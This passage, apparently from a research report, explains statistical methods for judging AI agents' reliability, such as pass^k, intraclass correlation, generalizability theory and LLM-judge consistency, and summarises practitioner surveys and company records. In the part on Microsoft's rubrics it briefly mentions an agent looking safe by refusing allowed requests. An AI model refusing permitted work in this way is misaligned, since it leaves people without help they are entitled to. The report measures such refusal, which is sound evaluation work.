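*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that the formulas require independent runs. If all three runs take place while the cancellation tool is down, they will fail together. The formulas can also mislead when applied to a success rate averaged across tasks. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 34%, but one that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never on the rest has a pass^3 of 70%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate both measures for each task before averaging.

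Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs overall. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks (its pass^20 score) and in about 36% of runs on the others. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only 0.03% of them. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%, so its result varied between runs on more than three quarters of them.

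The usual estimate of pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is right on average, but for a single task run ten times it jumps from 2% with eight successes to 20% with nine and 100% with ten. A reliable estimate therefore requires many tasks, or many more runs than k.

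A small gap between pass@k and pass^k doesn't mean that an agent is good. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3 for one type of task because it failed every time.

### How much agents vary between runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 simulated customer service tasks. For each task they calculated (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if three to two.

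Consistency was low for all the models. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because factors such as server load and rounding can still change the output. The reasoning models had no temperature setting, so they ran with their defaults. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

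Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. But an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect score under their formula, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing repeatedly.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, 42% of the combinations tested finished in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task. El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluators should treat such variation as a signal rather than noise, since an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even with a strong average.

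### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the success rates on different tasks, and σ²_within is the variance between runs of the same task. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). Suppose two agents each handle four equally common kinds of cancellation:

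| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cancellation | 100% | 80% |
| Cancellation with a refund | 100% | 80% |
| Shared account | 90% | 75% |
| Disputed charge | 10% | 65% |
| **Average success** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Variance between tasks | 0.143 | 0.004 |
| Variance between runs | 0.045 | 0.184 |
| **ICC** | **0.76** | **0.02** |

If the company sends disputed charges to a person, the steady agent succeeds on 97% of the remaining tasks and the erratic one on 78%. The average success rate of 75% does not show this difference.

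Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each GAIA question and on each of 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's easier levels and after about 32 on its hardest.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation (ICC) also improves. This is poor advice, because a model can have a higher ICC even when its results vary more between runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63 and the older GPT-4o had 0.30, from which they conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But their published variances imply that two runs of GPT-5 on the same question would give different results about 19% of the time,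 compared with 9% for GPT-4o, which got nearly everything wrong. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rates differed far more between questions. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting the variance between runs next to the ICC.

### Generalizability theory

The ICC describes one agent. To compare several, evaluators also need to know whether some agents do better on particular tasks or with particular graders. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, separates these effects. Suppose the company gives two agents these average rubric scores:

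| | Plain cancellation | Disputed charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Agent B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| **Average** | **80** | **65** | **72.5** |

Agent A's score of 90 on plain cancellations is the overall average of 72.5, plus 2.5 because A is the better agent overall, plus 7.5 because plain cancellations are easier, plus 7.5 because A is particularly good at them. The last effect, the interaction between agent and task, can change the ranking. If more than two thirds of the tests were disputed charges, B would have the higher average. Task difficulty alone doesn't affect the ranking, since both agents face the same tasks.

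With more agents, tasks and graders, an evaluator can estimate a variance for each effect and calculate how dependable the ranking is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people taking a test. For agents it becomes:

Eρ² = σ²_agent / (σ²_agent + σ²_agent×task / n_tasks + σ²_agent×grader / n_graders + σ²_rest / (n_tasks × n_graders))

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is near 1 when another set of tasks and graders would rank the agents in much the same way. Suppose the variance is 16 between agents, 160 for the agent-by-task interaction, 1 for the agent-by-grader interaction and 40 for the residual. With one task and one grader, the coefficient is 16 / (16 + 160 + 1 + 40), or 0.07. With 40 tasks and one grader, the agent-by-task and residual variances are divided by 40, and the coefficient rises to 16 / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1), or 0.73. Adding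 tasks doesn't reduce the agent-by-grader variance. If that variance were 16 because graders strongly favoured different agents, even an unlimited number of tasks with one grader would give only 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.50.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar ceiling in real leaderboards. Using mainly data from nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, they studied the effect of the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, were very dependable, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had coefficients of only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold than with another. A company buying a finished agent needs the system rankings, but one choosing a model to build on needs the less dependable model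 rankings.

Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, the set of tasks on live websites, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would help much more, raising the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection costing about $19,000 would rank models about as reliably as the full set, which cost more than $47,000. Most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are rough.

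Safety rankings may depend even more on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for five models tested on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 59% of the variance. But with only five models, the coefficient's interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show how dependable the ranking was.

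### Grading the same work again

An LLM judge can grade the same work differently on repeated runs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and had two LLM judges each grade 52 of the submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of these submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

On individual criteria, however, Opus 5.5 was the more consistent judge. Its four ratings matched on 93% to 95% of criteria, compared with 88% to 90% for Astra. The overall grade depends on all-must-pass rules, so one changed rating can alter it only if the submission meets the other criteria. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger share of Astra's rating changes were on submissions that were failing anyway. Evaluators who use such rules should therefore measure how often the overall grade repeats,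 since agreement on individual criteria can be a poor guide to it.

LLM judges grade more consistently when the question is concrete. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), LLM judges graded agent trajectories repeatedly. Agreement across repeated runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.93 for whether the agent worked efficiently and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower for the quality of its plan.

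A model judge's general preferences can vary across repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open models judged pairs of chatbot conversations three times. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the same models checked summaries for factual errors, taking the majority of three verdicts raised Qwen's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. With random sampling turned off, which makes a judge repeat its verdict, accuracy was 79.2%.

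Repetition can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting, but that the judges' severity hardly changed with temperature.

An LLM judge can also look accurate on average when people disagree widely. In *BenGER* (2026), the highest and lowest human scores for the same German legal answer differed by 23.9 points on average, yet the judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. The judge's scores for whether the result was correct correlated with human scores at 0.76 on answers written by people, but only 0.62 on answers written by models, which are the kind graded in agent evaluation.

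### The same request from different users

An agent that works for one user may fail for another whose screen looks different. Park, Shim and Gong (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* with six phone agents and ten invented users. They filled copies of apps such as Spotify and Reddit with content that matched each user's interests, then gave every agent 120 tasks per user, such as opening a particular post or playing a recent song. Half of the tasks had the same target for every user, and the other half used an item from the user's own content.

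Mean success was 50.0%, ranging from 43.8% to 53.1% across personas. Individual agents succeeded for all ten personas on only 16.7% to 25.8% of the task types.

Some of the 9.3-point gap between the best and worst personas may be chance. Each persona's figure comes from 720 results. If those results were independent coin tosses, the best and worst of ten identical personas would still differ by about six points on average. Park and colleagues report no repeated runs and no significance test for the gap.

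There is stronger evidence that personal content causes difficulty. All six agents completed fewer of the intermediate steps on screens whose content depended on the persona, by an average of 12 percentage points. They often chose another item before the right one had appeared on screen. Part of the difference may be unrelated to personalisation, since finding a post in a long feed is harder than pressing a navigation button that everyone has.

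Training can raise an agent's average success rate without making it more consistent across users. After ordinary fine-tuning on example tasks, one agent's success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of task types on which it succeeded for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training that rewarded success on personalised screens raised the success rate to 64.5% and the share to 27.5%. The researchers had chosen the training tasks partly from earlier results on the test personas, so the gain may be smaller for new users.

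### More tasks, more runs or more graders

Suppose the streaming company can pay for 120 gradings per agent. It has estimated the variances from the earlier example and found that the 160 for agent and task consists of 100 from the tasks themselves and 60 from differences between runs. These are the generalizability coefficients for four ways to spend the money:

| Design | Graders have few favourites (variance 1) | Graders have strong favourites (variance 16) |
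|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks, one run each, one grader | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 40 tasks, three runs each, one grader | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 40 tasks, one run each, three graders per run | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 120 tasks, one run each, split among three graders | 0.89 | 0.70 |

With one reliable grader, the company should add tasks. A new task averages out both the differences between tasks and those between runs, while another run of an old task averages out only the second. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point about measuring one agent's success rate. Their variance formula, for n tasks with T runs each, is:

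Variance = σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nT)

When variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 400 runs split across 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs split across ten tasks. The ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% when the two variances are equal.

If graders favour particular agents, adding graders helps more than any other change. The last design is best in both columns because it adds graders without reducing the number of tasks. Each grader needs to score every agent's work on the tasks they receive, or an agent could lose because it was assigned the strictest grader. The company should also have all three graders score a small shared sample, because otherwise it can't tell how much they differ.

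More runs are worth paying for when the company has no more tasks, or when it wants to know pass^k or the variance between runs. The third design needs only 40 runs per agent, so it is attractive if running the agent costs much more than grading it.

*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) found that the number of tasks each student completed limited the dependability of scores more than the number of raters per task, as is usual in educational testing. Agent evaluators can't assume the same, because an LLM judge may favour text from its own model family.

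### When a lead is smaller than the noise

Evaluators often overstate their precision by treating repeated runs of the same question as independent. GPT-5 scored 77.3% on 50 FRAMES questions, each run 64 times. Treating all 3,200 results as independent gives a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points. The published margin, which allows for the small number of questions, is about ±8.5 points.

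When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they differ show which is better. McNemar's test uses those counts. Let x be the number of tasks that only the first agent passed and y the number that only the second passed:

χ² = (|x − y| − 1)² / (x + y)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose one agent passes 82 of 100 cancellation tasks and another passes 76. If the first passed 14 tasks that the second failed, and the second passed 8 that the first failed, χ² is 25/22, or about 1.1, and the lead could easily be chance. If the first passed 6 tasks that the second failed, and the second passed none that the first failed, χ² is 25/6, or about 4.2, and the same six-point lead is significant.

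The test takes the verdicts as given, so the company also has to check the grading. It can grade the same runs twice and count how often the verdict changes. Suppose an LLM judge changes 12% of its verdicts. The variance from grading is half of that, 0.06 per verdict, so for two agents with 100 runs each:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.06 / 100) = 3.5 percentage points

The judge's inconsistency alone could then produce a lead of up to about seven points, or about four if the company averaged three gradings of each run. The choice of tasks and the agents' own variation could add to this.

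*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had one judge grade 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the average score was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, and *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

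## Surveys and records of agents in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Organisations that use agents for real work also evaluate them, and some have described their methods or given researchers access to their records.

### How teams say they evaluate agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 respondents said how they evaluated their agent. They could choose several methods:

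| Method | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 23 of 31 | 74% |
| LLM judge | 16 of 31 | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 13 of 31 | 42% |
| Both human review and an LLM judge | 12 of 31 | 39% |

With so few respondents, the true share using human review could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and the counts for LLM judges and rule-based checks differ by only three. Because respondents could choose several answers, the 74% figure shows only that these teams use human evaluation, although Pan and colleagues write that they "depend primarily on human evaluation".

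Human review here also covers two activities. In some teams, experts check an agent's answers during development, while in others a person approves each action before it happens, as when an engineer decides whether to carry out the agent's recommendation. Approval can stop a bad action, but it measures the agent's performance only if someone records and counts the decisions.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and their professional networks. The 86 systems don't include agents that companies had already abandoned, so the survey can't show that human review is the reason these agents survived. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

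Speed mattered less than research on chatbots would suggest. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer. Many of these agents work in the background on jobs that would take a person much longer, such as preparing an insurance approval. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed responses in real time. Latency was the hardest problem for teams building voice agents.

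Higher productivity was the most common reason for using an agent, cited by 80% of respondents, but only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Without a comparison, users can only estimate whether the agent saves time, and the developers' estimates in METR's trial were very inaccurate.

### Combining people and judges on live work

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of an agent. The other five built their own benchmarks, and four of those teams used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

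Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Typically, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence ones plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the experts would miss the judge's high-confidence errors.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) has some figures on how well this kind of combination works. For one business agent, it compares three ways of deciding whether the agent completed its task, using independently reviewed human labels as the correct answers:

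| Reviewer | Accuracy | Share of completed tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 75.6% | 53.8% |
| Human alone | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Both together | 82.1% | 76.9% |

The combination did best, but the evidence is weak. The figures imply that the agent completed about a third of its tasks, so a reviewer who called every task incomplete would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as the human reviewers. The percentages could also have come from a sample as small as 78 conversations. If so, the combination was right about five more conversations than the judge alone. The study reports no significance tests and says that its results do not establish that the combination is better.

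A more recent interview study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), covered products built on language models in general. The practitioners wanted automated evaluation that could handle large volumes, but still relied heavily on their own intuition, user feedback and experts. One found numerical scores less useful than examples of where and why the experience had been poor. These interviews suggest that human judgement remained important after 2025, but they can't show whether the 74% has changed.

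### Companies' accounts of their own practice

Some companies are relying more on code to grade agents. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes businesses becoming savvier about evaluation as they give agents longer and more important tasks. Anthropic advises using code to grade wherever possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly as an additional check, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the survey.

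The difference may come from the kind of work being graded. Pan and colleagues suggest that their respondents relied on human graders because simple rules can't capture quality in customer support or human resources. But *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post from the data company Scale AI, notes that benchmarks now use programmatic checks for professional work such as building spreadsheets and drafting financial memos. Only a repeat of the survey would show whether the share of teams using such checks has risen above 42%.

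The video-editing company Descript combines several kinds of measure. According to Anthropic, Descript's team asks whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked and did it well. The team began with manual grading, then moved to LLM judges that apply the team's own criteria, with periodic human checks. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript replays real users' projects after each model change and measures quality, cost, latency, errors and token use in under six hours. Descript then uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development.

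Microsoft sells tools for a similar process. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) starts from a common problem: a reviewer's comment applies to one response, but the next version of the agent will write a different one. Its solution has three steps:

1. Reviewers read records of real conversations and add ratings, tags, comments and the response they expected.
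2. A language model turns these notes into criteria for that particular test case. If the comment says that the agent explained refunds but omitted the 30-day deadline, the criterion becomes that the response must state the deadline.
3. An LLM judge applies the criteria to later versions of the agent. It compares their responses with the reviewer's expected response separately, and the software keeps that expected response word for word.

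Microsoft recommends reviewing the generated criteria before using them. A comment can be a poor basis for a rule. If a manager at the streaming company writes "should have mentioned the pause option" about a customer who was going abroad for the summer, the criterion would suit that customer but not one who had just explained that she was closing a dead relative's account.

In a companion post, Microsoft (2026) describes two other kinds of rubric, which apply the same criteria to every case. The quality rubric uses either weighted scores from 1 to 5 or a checklist on which every applicable item must pass. The safety rubric reports separately whether the agent did something forbidden and whether it refused something allowed, so that an agent can't look safe by refusing everything. With weighted scores, customers spent too long tuning weights for 10 to 20 criteria, and high scores on other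 criteria could hide the failure of an essential one. Microsoft added the checklist option in response.

These accounts show what companies do, recommend or sell, but not whether their agents improved as a result. Heavy use of a method also doesn't show that it is accurate. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of LLM judge calls a day on its evaluation service. That figure is useful for understanding the cost of judging, but it doesn't measure how often the judges are right.

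A process based on reviewers' comments also finds faults only in the conversations the reviewers read. Microsoft gives the example of a team that reviews 50 of 10,000 conversations. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Choosing conversations with complaints or errors makes reviewers more likely to find a fault, but not one that customers can't see.

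### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies' records can show what happens after people start using agents, including effects that nobody was testing for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged.

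The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The average number per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers showed little sign of gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase, because the target, the tools, the models and the review process all changed during the study. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests.

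Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. In the view of He and colleagues, these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is reassuring, but the company's total volume had roughly tripled, so developers reverted about three times as many changes. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem. Developers may never revert code that works but makes the next feature harder to build, and problems in changes from the last months of the study had little time to appear.

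Meanwhile, reviewing changed considerably:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests. A benchmark of coding agents could not have shown this increase, because it doesn't include human reviewers. The company's own target didn't reflect it either, since a merged pull request counts the same whether a person studied it or approved it without comment.

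### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work further towards the people who use it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who adopted AI tools. Each was matched with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently:

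| Measure | Multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

An evaluator would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited increase in finished software. The doubled load on reviewers in the study by He and colleagues fits this explanation.

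The size of the drop is less certain. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to exclude anyone who made no release in the 11 weeks before adopting AI. Among Claude Code users, this left 2,800 developers, compared with 17,346 for commits. The rows therefore describe partly different people, and the release figure omits developers whose first release was made possible by AI. A small bug fix also counts as one release, the same as a major new version.

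The multiples are averages of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. AI had larger effects on less active developers. This may be one reason the estimate for pull requests is so much higher than the 1.46 in the company study.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

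### Waiting for the result

For some agents, the result that matters most comes long after the task. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approvals. The team finds out about mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost. The streaming company has the same problem with false reports of a cancellation.

A company may change the model, the instructions and the discount policy before customers complain, and then it can't tell which change affected the number of complaints. An A/B test solves this by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version over the same period. Anthropic recommends such tests for measuring real outcomes, but warns that they can take weeks and need enough users.

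If 4% of customers who ask to cancel later dispute a charge, and the company hopes a new version will reduce this to 3%, it would need about 5,300 customers on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would then have to wait for the next billing date. The company can't do that for every small change to the agent, but it could use one such test to find out whether the version that does better on the database check also leads to fewer disputed charges. If it doesn't, the company should examine the check before using it to approve another version.
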